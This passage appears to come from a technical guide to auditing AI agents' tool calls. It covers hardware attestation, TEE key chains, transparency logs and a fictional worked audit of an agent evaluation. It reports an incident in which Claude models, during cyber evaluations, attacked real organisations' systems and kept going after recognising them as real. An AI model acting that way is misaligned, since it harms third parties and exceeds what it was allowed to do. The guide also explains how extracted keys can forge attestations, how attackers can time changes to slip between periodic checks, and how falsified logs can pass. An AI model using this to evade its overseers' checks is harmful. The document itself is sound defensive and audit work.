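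*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes MICA, a system that attests the connections between programs as well as the programs themselves. Each program runs in its own TEE and has a policy that lists the channels it may use. The policy can also restrict the channels of the programs it talks to. The firmware connects two TEEs only if their policies agree, and then attests the whole group. A ticket server, its database and a network proxy could form such a group, with the proxy as the only way out. One attestation would then show the auditor that no other memory channel, declared or undeclared, led outside the group.

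Attesting a group of two TEEs took 246 milliseconds, and a group of three took 598. That would be slow for every call but acceptable when a group starts. The prototype works only on Arm's TEE design and requires all the programs to share one physical machine, so it can't cover a second company's remote service. MICA is meant to stop data from leaking, and Al Sadi and colleagues assume that each program does its advertised job, so a ticket server that falsely reports success would satisfy MICA's policies.

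### Continuous attestation

Another approach is to check the server at regular intervals, whether or not a call is due. The draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, by Spina and colleagues, proposes this. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, published it on 16 July with the University of Kansas and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, with comments due by 31 August. Both companies sell the kind of technology the draft calls for, so they have a commercial interest in frequent checks, but the concern about checking only at start-up is sound.

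The draft divides the evidence into three layers:

- The platform layer covers the processor, its firmware and the start-up process.
- The image layer covers the software that the machine should contain.
- The runtime layer covers what happens afterwards, including changes to the kernel, new programs and unexpected network connections.

By default, the machine collects runtime evidence every 60 seconds. A program called the appraiser, inside or beside the TEE, compares the evidence with the expected values. It keeps the detailed evidence private and releases a signed result of pass, alert or fail. If results stop arriving, the system by default marks the machine as failed after two intervals. A relying party should also be able to request an immediate check.

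Each result carries a time and a number that rises with each new result, and a restart resets the count, so an auditor can check a call later. Suppose the agent updated T-17 at 14:02:20, and the ticket server has passing results numbered 811 at 14:02:00 and 812 at 14:03:00. The server was in an approved state before and after the call and didn't restart in between. The auditor still has to show that this machine answered the call, for example through the server's attested key.

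Brief changes can fall between two checks. If a change lasts *d* seconds, checks come every *T* seconds, and the change starts at a random moment, the chance that a check coincides with it is

min(1, *d*/*T*)

If checks run every 60 seconds, a change that lasts 10 seconds has only a one-in-six chance of overlapping a check. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the checks. Shorter intervals help, and so would checks at unpredictable times. *ESAU* (2026) gives a default interval of 2 seconds for Keylime, which attests machines through their TPMs.

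| | ACLE-MCP | Draft with MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| When the check happens | Before each protected call, with a recent appraisal | Every 60 seconds by default, and on request |
| Link to a particular call | The lease names the call and the workload | The auditor has to match times and machines |
| Changes while the tool runs | Outside the check before execution | Later checks may detect them |
| Main gap in timing | Between the appraisal and the call | Between two periodic checks |
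| Evidence that it works | A prototype with mostly simulated attestation | A specification under review |

The runtime layer also has limits. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the server's usual behaviour may go unnoticed. An attack that changes only data, such as a flag that gives a user administrator rights, may trigger no alarm. Ordinary file measurements can miss code loaded by Python and similar languages, which many tool servers use. The draft requires systems to disclose such gaps in their kernel monitoring, so the auditor should read that disclosure before relying on a "pass".

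The two approaches could work together. When the agent requests a refund, ACLE-MCP's verifier could request an immediate check and put the result in the lease. If a later periodic check failed, the lease issuer could cancel that server's active leases. Spina and colleagues already require a failed check to cancel any unexpired statements that the machine met its security requirements. The ticket company would still have to connect the two systems. The draft leaves repeated attestation during sessions between agents to future work.

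## Judge the hardware and keys on which the proofs rest

A recent attestation that names both the call and the ticket server is only as reliable as the key that signed it. In October 2025, researchers announced that they had extracted such a key from a current Intel server processor using less than $1,000 of equipment. Anyone with that key can sign a quote for a server that never ran in a TEE. The auditor therefore needs to know which keys a quote relies on and who could obtain them, which depends largely on who can open the machine's case.

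### From the ticket server up to the chip maker

On Intel hardware, SGX and TDX share one chain of keys. An Intel program on the machine signs the ticket server's measurement *M* with an attestation key. A second Intel program signs that attestation key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which belongs to one particular machine. Intel certifies the PCK, and Intel's root certificate is the auditor's trust anchor:

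Intel's root → certificate(PCK, chip identifier) → Sign<sub>PCK</sub>(attestation key) → Sign<sub>attestation key</sub>(*M*, report data)

AMD's chain is shorter. The processor normally signs its report with a key derived from a secret in the chip, and AMD certifies that key.

| Level | What it contributes | Who could falsify evidence there |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket server | Handles the call and signs the reply | Someone who exploits a flaw in it or copies its signing key |
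| Firmware and microcode | Isolate and measure the server | Someone who can load malicious versions |
| Attestation key and platform key | Sign the measurement | Someone who extracts either key |
| The maker's certificates | Tie the key to a genuine chip | The maker, or a thief who steals a certificate authority's key |
| The verifier's software | Checks everything above | Someone who exploits a flaw in it |

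Firmware flaws do occur. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's check of microcode signatures used an insecure hash, so an attacker could load malicious microcode beneath an SEV-SNP machine. A quote includes the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse versions with known flaws, but it can't screen out undisclosed ones.

The certificate level may also include more authorities than the auditor expects. In the chain NVIDIA describes for the TPMs in its network switches, each factory has its own authority for certifying devices. Someone who stole one factory's key could certify a device that doesn't exist.

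### What each kind of hardware measures

The retailer's cloud company may offer a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates a TPM chip. It can record what a virtual machine loaded, but the cloud company runs it and vouches for its key. The other common options rely on a chip maker's key.

| Hardware | What it measures | What the cloud company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual TPM | The software that the machine loads at start-up | Falsify the measurements or read the machine's memory |
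| AMD SEV-SNP | The initial contents of a protected virtual machine | Attack the hardware physically |
| Intel TDX | The same, with room for components that load later | Attack the hardware physically |
| NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode | The GPU's firmware and settings | Attack the hardware physically, or present a GPU from another machine |

This explains why *cMCP* rates TPMs as medium assurance. Even a physical TPM adds its own weaknesses. *TEE Anchor*, a September 2026 paper from the Japanese company Acompany, cites TPM-Fail, an attack on TPM keys that requires no physical access.

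Some clouds mix the categories. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that Azure wraps SEV-SNP and TDX evidence in a virtual TPM, and the Trustee verifier has to treat this combination as a separate platform. The auditor has to follow the link from the chip maker's report to the virtual TPM's key and trust the software that implements the virtual TPM.

GPU evidence matters mainly when the model runs on the machine being checked, since a ticket server rarely needs a GPU. Intel's verification service collects the TDX and GPU evidence independently and forwards the GPU part to NVIDIA's service. Both pieces of evidence can be valid even if they come from different machines, so the auditor also needs evidence that the measured program was using that particular GPU.

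### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Two research teams used this property in three attacks, each time placing a device called an interposer between the memory modules and the rest of the machine.

The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and the Battering RAM attack, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, succeeded on machines with the older DDR4 memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of their interposers at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven says its own cost less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that attackers could use either method against SGX attestation keys.

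The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Their paper, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), reports attacks on SGX and TDX on 5th-generation Xeon processors and on SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5. Earlier work had priced such equipment at around $170,000. The team kept its spending under $1,000, mostly by buying second-hand, and writes that hobbyists could do the same.

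On Intel, the team extracted the PCK from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully patched platform. The holder of that key can sign any SGX or TDX report, so a forger could run an altered ticket server on an ordinary laptop and present a quote with the approved measurement `9f3c…`, the auditor's own nonce and the altered server's public key. That quote would pass every check described so far. The team also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as its own, and passed GPU attestation without any TEE protection.

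The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Siddique goes further, writing that TEE.fail took attestation keys from SEV-SNP systems. An attacker with a stolen program key can still sign a false "Ticket T-17 updated" that appears to come from an attested server. But stealing that key requires access to the ticket server's own machine, whereas someone forging Intel attestations can use a key from any suitable machine they can open.

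Intel and AMD say they never promised protection against this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected and treats such attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. Intel offers an integrity mode on its newer Xeons that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't claim the mode stops the passive reading in TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

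That position is consistent, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had described it months before TEE.fail. But it leaves the auditor with a problem, because a machine can remain "UpToDate" after someone has attacked it. The status covers known firmware flaws, not whether anyone has opened the case.

### Who can open the case

An attestation from a TEE in the retailer's own building is therefore weak evidence that the retailer hasn't tampered with it. The same machine in an independent data centre gives better evidence, because the retailer would need help from someone inside. Brief access by one insider might still be enough, since *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the attack time at 15 minutes with prepared equipment.

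| Where the TEE stands | How much it shows against the retailer | How much it shows against the ticket company |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's building | Little | More, if the retailer is independent |
| The ticket company's building | More, if the two don't collude | Little |
| An independent cloud | More, unless cloud staff help | More, unless cloud staff help |

A developer that tests its own agent in its own data centre has the same problem as the retailer in the first row.

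On Intel hardware, the machine's location helps only if the auditor can tell which processor signed the quote. Otherwise the retailer could rent an uncompromised machine in a good data centre, extract the key from a used processor bought separately, and use it to forge quotes that pass as the rented machine's. Intel's certificate ties each PCK to one chip identifier, so the forged quotes would carry the used processor's identifier. An auditor with a list of processors in known custody would reject them.

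### Schemes that identify the custodian

A chip identifier is just a number until somebody says where the chip is. Several schemes let a third party do so.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, through a key reserved for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP | Part of AMD's firmware specification |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The owner, or a party that signs for it | SGX and TDX | Open-source tools and an Internet-Draft |
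| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The data-centre operator, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines | Research design |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that share a registry | Chips that its members register | Registry with a majority vote for additions |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation with its own certificate authority | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Public prototype |

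DCEA combines what Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* calls two roots of trust, the chip manufacturer and the data-centre operator. TEE Anchor avoids the TPM by having the organisation sign a certificate that contains the chip's identifier. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. This added about 5 milliseconds to a check on TDX or SGX, while a TPM quote in DCEA takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The test for Arm's TEE used emulated hardware because no production machines existed.

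POE uses the same idea and is probably the one most worth following, since Intel includes it with its own attestation software. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the endorsement as a signed statement that a given machine belongs to a named owner. The July draft, an individual submission by Intel staff, lets the auditor decide whose signatures to accept and allows the signer and the owner to be different parties. A retailer could sign a statement that a cloud company owns a particular machine, so the auditor should accept only signers it has reason to trust.

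A cloud company may own a machine that stands in a customer's building, so the auditor should ask the company to confirm which site the processor is in and who can enter it.

None of these schemes protects against a custodian that attacks its own machines, and TEE Anchor says so. A key could also have leaked before the custodian received the machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod points out that someone could steal a key from a processor months or years before it was installed and use the key later. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a machine changes owner. The reset gives the machine a new platform identity, so endorsements of the old identity no longer match.

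### Old records after a flaw or a leak

Suppose the auditor checks T-17 in October, and a problem has come to light since the call in August. What to do with the record depends on the problem.

| What happened | New calls | Records from before |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate expired | Require a current one | Keep them if independent evidence dates them within its validity |
| Someone disclosed a firmware flaw | Refuse until the machine has the fix | Keep them with less confidence, depending on who could have used the flaw |
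| An attestation key leaked | Refuse quotes that depend on it | Reject them unless independent evidence dates them before the leak |
| The ticket server's signing key leaked | Require a new key and a new attestation | Treat its signed replies in the same way |
| The machine left its custodian | Refuse the old endorsement | Keep them if independent evidence dates them before the move |

Firmware flaws require the most judgement. If exploiting a flaw takes administrative control of the host, a record from the retailer's own machine gives little protection against tampering by the retailer, who has that control. A record from the ticket company's cloud machine may lose very little of its value, because the retailer never had administrative control there. Records made before the flaw was disclosed may also be unreliable, since someone may have known about it earlier.

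A leaked key raises a different difficulty. The thief can sign a record today and date it last August, so the date inside the record is worthless. The auditor needs a date from someone without the key, and should accept the record only if

*t*<sub>seen</sub> < *t*<sub>leak</sub>

where *t*<sub>seen</sub> is when an independent party first held the record's hash and *t*<sub>leak</sub> is the earliest time at which the key could have leaked. For a second-hand processor of unknown history, *t*<sub>leak</sub> may fall before the ticket company ever installed it, and then no record passes.

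The POE draft has a useful rule for checks after the event. The verifier takes the period that the endorsement covers, narrows it to the time when all the signing certificates were valid, and tests whether a time supplied by whoever runs the check falls within it. An auditor can therefore supply the time of the tool call instead of today's date. But whoever supplies the time can choose one that passes, so it has to come from independent evidence.

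Revocation can be slow because the chip maker must first learn of the compromise and may then take time to act, according to TEE Anchor. Elod asked on Intel's forum how long quotes signed with a stolen PCK would remain acceptable, and the thread still had no reply in November 2025. TEE Anchor lets the custodian publish its own revocation list, and checking the list added less than a millisecond.

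POE has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, so a machine sold after two years could keep a valid endorsement for three more, unless someone resets the machine or revokes the signer's certificate. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter lifetimes. They also suggest a separate intermediate certificate for each fleet, so that revoking it cancels all of that fleet's endorsements without affecting other fleets.

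### What a public registry adds

A transparency log can supply the independent date. The retailer sends the log a hash of each record, and the log returns a receipt with the other hashes needed to recompute the log's signed digest. For a log of *n* entries, a receipt needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* of these hashes. For example, AgenTrust's package page for TRACE lists a June release as entry number 1,803,839,626 in the log of Sigstore, a public service for signing software. In a single tree of that size, a receipt would need only about 31 hashes.

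For T-17, an August entry would let the auditor detect three things:

- **Deletion.** As with a provider's published reference values, removing the entry later would leave a trace.
- **Backdating.** A record that the retailer invents in October can't have an August entry.
- **Different versions.** If the retailer gives a customer one record and the auditor another, at most one of them matches the entry.

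The log's operator could still show different lists to different people. Auditors can detect this, but only if they compare the signed digests they receive.

A log entry shows only the latest time at which the retailer could have made a record. A fresh nonce from the auditor shows the earliest, so a record that contains a nonce issued at 14:00 and enters the log at 14:10 was made within those ten minutes. If the retailer registers an August record in September, it has had weeks to rewrite the record. The auditor and retailer should therefore agree on a short deadline for registration before the agent starts work.

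TRACE has a field for the address of a record's log entry, and in June AgenTrust described a public registry for these entries. In late July, Siddique still listed anchoring each record in a log as work in progress, so some TRACE records may not have an entry. The sample record uses an address under the project's own domain, which suggests that the maintainers of the format will also run the log. Siddique proposes to keep the format open and make vouching for evidence a commercial service, and he concedes that this could concentrate trust in a few firms.

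TRACE names SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF group's work on a common design for such logs, for anchoring. In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, a transparency service checks the statement against its registration policy and logs it, and anyone can verify the resulting receipt offline. A common format would let the auditor check receipts from several operators with one program. The June package page gives only SCITT's role, so an auditor should ask which version of the SCITT specifications a receipt follows.

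A log can't guarantee that its entries are true. It would issue a valid receipt for a quote signed with a stolen PCK, or for a genuine record of a false reply. The retailer could also register two contradictory records of the same session and later produce whichever suits it. If the log contains only hashes, the auditor can't tell that the second entry belongs to the retailer. Requiring each entry to include the session's number and the gateway's public key would expose the duplicate.

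## A worked check of one agent run with four servers

Agents often use several tool servers in one run, and an auditor may have different evidence for each. In this fictional example, an evaluation company tests an agent for a hospital group that may buy it, and reports that the agent solved 38 of 50 research tasks (76%) with 412 tool calls. The hospital group asks an auditor to check the report.

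The evaluator ran the agent program, a gateway, a grading program and a code sandbox (a tool that runs code the agent writes) from one measured image, in a TEE at an independent data centre. As in *Attestable Audits*, the attestation covered hashes of the tasks and the answer key. The model ran on its developer's machines. The image's network rules allowed connections only to the developer's API and the approved tool servers.

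### Settle the claim first

"The agent solved 38 of 50 tasks" is too vague to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The parties have to settle all of this before anyone reads the records.

Zhao's invented teaching example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The narrower, auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission a person had approved beforehand. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorisation server's complete log contains no matching permission, so this email contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log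 for that hour. Zhao calls this one undecidable because a permission missing from the surviving records may still have existed. Zhao has not tested the method, but evaluations also need to distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from missing evidence that leaves it undecidable.

In the hospital group's case, the auditor and the evaluator agree on this claim: version 3.2 of the agent made one attempt at each of the 50 tasks in task set 5 between 1 and 3 September, and 38 of its answers matched the answer key. The evaluator put the list of 50 attempts in a transparency log before the first run. Otherwise it could have run 60 tasks and reported the best 50. In the test of *ClaimReceipt* with 30 planned runs, withholding one final record made the coverage verdict inconclusive, although the other 29 formed a valid chain.

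### What the auditor finds for each server

| Server and calls | Claim needed | Evidence held | Parties still trusted | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox, 300 | The reviewed program ran the agent's code and returned its output | Attestation of the shared image, and a record of each request and result | The chip maker, the data centre and the laboratory that reviewed the code | Server code verified |
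| Remote database, 60 | The reviewed program answered from the agreed dataset | A recent quote that covers the TLS key and a hash of the dataset | The chip maker, the database's cloud company and the code's reviewer | Server code verified |
| Public data service, 40 | The service returned these figures | A Web Proof for each call | The notary and the service | Origin only |
| Built-in search, 12 | The search ran and returned these pages | Search reports in the replies from the developer's API | The model's developer | Developer's word |

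The auditor has verified the server's code for 360 calls (87.4%) and only the origin of the reply for 40 (9.7%). For the other 12 calls (2.9%), the auditor has only the developer's word.

"Origin only" may be good enough for the public data service. If the tasks ask what that service publishes, the evaluation needs only proof of origin. The searches are a bigger problem, partly because the developer benefits from a high score and the data service presumably doesn't.

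The total of 412 also combines 400 calls that the gateway counted itself with 12 that the developer reported. The model may have searched more often than the developer reported.

### Why the share of calls misleads

The score is less certain than the 97.1% of calls with some proof would suggest. The 12 searches have no proof, and they fall in 9 tasks, 7 of which the agent solved. One search can decide a task if it returns a page with the answer. The agent may then make 20 verified calls to the sandbox that contribute nothing to the solution.

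The grading result is correct, since 38 answers matched the key, but the hospital group wants to know how well the agent does with a search tool that works as described. If the search found leaked answers, 76% is too high. If it failed to return useful pages, the agent might have solved the other two tasks under normal conditions.

Let *N* be the number of tasks, *S* the number solved, *u* the number of tasks with unproven calls and *s* the number of those that the agent solved. If the auditor treats all *u* tasks as unknown, the score lies in the range

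(*S* − *s*)/*N* ≤ score ≤ (*S* − *s* + *u*)/*N*

Here 38 − 7 = 31 solved tasks do not depend on the searches. The score is therefore between 31/50 (62%) and 40/50 (80%).

The width of the range is *u*/*N*, so it depends on how the calls are spread over the tasks. If all 12 searches had been in one solved task, the range would be 74% to 76%. If they had been in 12 different solved tasks, it would be 52% to 76%. The share of unproven calls is 2.9% in both cases. An agent can also lower that share without improving the evidence. If this agent had made another 300 sandbox calls to fix typing errors, the share would have dropped to 1.7%, but the range would still be 62% to 80%.

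Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this mismatch in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They checked how often Tongyi Deep Research, a web-search agent, came across pages containing both a test question and its answer. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, this happened in 769 of 33,155 turns (2.3%), but those turns affected 507 of 2,089 questions (24%).

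The effect on scores was much smaller. Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks, including milder kinds, raised scores by up to 4%. The agent could presumably have answered many of the affected questions anyway. The range of 62% to 80% is also a worst case, and the true effect of the searches is probably smaller.

The calculation also assumes that no task affects another. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, a search in task 4 could affect task 30, so the image should reset the agent's memory and the sandbox's files before each task. A reader who also distrusts the public data service should add its tasks to the unknown ones, counting each task once.

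Even with perfect evidence for every call, sampling error would give 38 out of 50 a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 86%. A larger test would narrow that interval, but it would not narrow the range caused by the searches if the agent still searched in the same share of tasks.

The easiest improvement would be to repeat the nine tasks with a search tool that runs behind the gateway, but the agent tested would then have a different search tool from the one the hospital group would buy.

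### Change one fact at a time

| Changed fact | Server code verified | Origin only | A party's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 (87.4%) | 40 (9.7%) | 12 (2.9%) |
| The database's attestation is a day old | 360, with one more assumption | 40 | 12 |
| The database's TLS ends outside its TEE | 300 (72.8%) | 100 (24.3%) | 12 (2.9%) |
| The sandbox runs outside the TEE | 60 (14.6%) | 40 (9.7%) | 312 (75.7%) |
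| Calls could bypass the gateway | 360 | 40 | 12, plus an unknown number without any record |

The database's attestation is a day old, but because the quote covers the database's TLS key, the auditor can keep the finding if they also assume that nobody changed the running program in the meantime. If the agreed rule required evidence less than an hour old, the 60 calls don't meet it, and the auditor should report them as origin only.

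If TLS ends outside the TEE, the quote no longer covers the key that protects the calls. The gateway's record still shows that the replies came from a machine with the database company's certificate, so the auditor has proof of origin. If the hospital group trusts the database company, the score's range stays the same. If it doesn't, every task with a database call becomes unknown as well.

If the sandbox ran outside the TEE, on the evaluator's ordinary machine, the evaluator could have altered its output, and the auditor has only the evaluator's word for 300 calls. If all 50 tasks used the sandbox, the range is 0% to 100%. But the gateway recorded the code and the output, so the auditor can repeat the calls under the original conditions and compare the outputs.

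If there is a way around the gateway, the findings for the recorded calls don't change, but "412 calls" becomes "at least 412 calls". Any of the other 41 tasks may include a search that nobody recorded, so the range of 62% to 80% no longer holds.

Zhao proves that better signatures can't fix this last problem. Two different runs can have identical records with valid signatures. In the first, the agent made only the recorded calls. In the second, it also fetched an answer through an unrecorded route. An auditor who has only those records must give both runs the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong for the second. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have been different if the extra call had happened.

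Logs can also omit calls without any dishonesty. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of agent harnesses, the programs that drive an agent and usually record what it does. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls that the model had requested. For example, when the model requests several calls at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Those calls never ran, so the number of executed calls is still right, but the record of what the model tried to do is incomplete.

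Dai and colleagues also made another harness, aider, write false logs in 28 runs, and its own hash chain was still valid every time. When 20 people checked 115 altered records, with three people per record, a majority of the three noticed only 37% of the alterations. A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The hospital group's measured gateway can keep that second log, as long as the agent program can't alter it.

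### How a valid record gets attached to the wrong claim

Suppose the agent's answer to task 17 is that the database lists 1,240 product recalls for 2025, but the evaluator attaches the record of a query about 2024. Or suppose the evaluator attaches records from version 3.3 of the agent to the score of version 3.2. Every signature and attestation passes in both cases, because the records themselves are genuine.

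Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a receipt that ties each claim to its own evidence:

1. The program that runs the agent records each step, including the answer, in order. It then computes a hash of the whole sequence, *D*<sub>run</sub>.
2. For each claim in the answer, it records the exact position of the claim's text and a hash of that text.
3. It records which passage of which source supports the claim, with the source's version and whether the agent had permission to read it.
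4. It combines all of this, along with a description of the run (the manifest), in one hash:

   *D*<sub>joint</sub> = *H*(*D*<sub>run</sub> ‖ *H*(claim) ‖ position ‖ *H*(sources) ‖ *H*(manifest))

5. The auditor cuts the claim out of the saved answer at the recorded position, reads the source passage again and recomputes the hashes.

If the evaluator moves the receipt to another claim or another run, at least one input changes and *D*<sub>joint</sub> no longer matches.

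Hu and colleagues test seven properties of the design separately. Four concern the record: the link to the claim, the link to the source, the order of events, and the source's version and access permission. Two concern repetition. An auditor should be able to recheck the saved files, and a new run should produce the same trace. The last property is that the agent never sees the answer key.

The team made 1,280 substitutions, 128 of each of ten kinds, such as swapping receipts between runs or replacing a source with an older version. The check detected 1,275 of them (99.6%). Comparing hashes should in principle catch them all, so anyone who adopts the design should find out why five got through. When the team removed one property at a time, detection of the matching attack dropped to 1.6–6.3%, while detection of the others stayed the same.

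The joint receipt exposed 99% of the cases in which someone had moved a claim. A citation and a separate log of the run, both valid, exposed only 18%, and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%. A run number shows that two records belong to the same run, but a run can contain many claims. The joint receipt takes up about 1.9 kilobytes, and checking it takes half a millisecond.

A correctly attached source may still fail to support the claim. In a test on 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages, checking only that the receipt was valid accepted 93.75% of the unsupported claims. A rule that compared the words in the claim and the passage accepted 32%. Adding checks for numbers, names, dates and contradictory words reduced this to 7%, but also rejected about 15% of the supported claims. Someone should read the passage when the claim is important.

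Hu and colleagues assume that the program that runs the agent and writes the log can be trusted. The hospital group has no reason to assume this about the evaluator's program, so the measured image should include it.

### When the wrong machines answer

In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which this happened. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

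One fictional target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, found the real one, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually identified the system as real, but that did not lead it to stop the attack.

A perfect record of the tool calls might not have revealed the error. An attested sandbox would have run the same commands and returned the same genuine output, and the auditor would have marked every call "server code verified". The auditor also needed to know which machines the commands reached from inside the sandbox. To check that, an auditor has to compare a list of the test's own machines with either network rules that the measurement covers or a log of every address the sandbox contacted. Anthropic writes that checking all routes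 to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner.

The July account also comes from the developer itself. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a later assessment by the company added a fourth incident and contradicted the July explanation. An outside account may follow. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to its internal systems and the right to publish their own findings on incidents, with limited redactions.

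### Wording the finding

The verbs in a finding should match the evidence. An auditor can write that the sandbox "ran" the code, that the data service "returned" the figures and that the developer "reported" the searches. "The agent searched the web 12 times" would claim too much. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a receiver asserted from what it did, for receipts that organisations exchange.

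"Attested evaluation" is too vague to be useful, because readers will assume it covers the score. The finding should also state each remaining assumption as a claim that could turn out to be false, and name the party it concerns. The phrase "subject to the usual limitations" does neither. Where a record is missing, the auditor should follow Zhao and name the record that would have settled the question.

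For the original example, with none of the four changes, the auditor could write:

> We checked the claim that version 3.2 of the agent, with one attempt at each of the 50 tasks in task set 5 between 1 and 3 September 2026, gave 38 answers that match the answer key. The records support this claim. The gateway recorded 400 tool calls. For 360 of them, hardware evidence ties the reply to server code that an independent laboratory reviewed. For the other 40, Web Proofs show that the public data service returned the recorded figures, but we did not check how the service produced them. The model's developer reported 12 further searches in nine tasks. We could not determine whether these searches took place or whether their results were complete. Evidence from the developer's search servers would have settled this. The agent solved 31 of the 41 tasks without reported searches, so if the other nine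 count as unknown, its score is between 62% and 80%. These findings assume that nobody has extracted the processors' attestation keys, that staff at the two data centres did not tamper with the machines, that the laboratory reviewed the code competently, and that the notary did not collude with the evaluator. They also assume that the measured network rules blocked every route around the gateway, and that the developer reported every task in which the model searched. We found no evidence against these assumptions, but we have not proved them.
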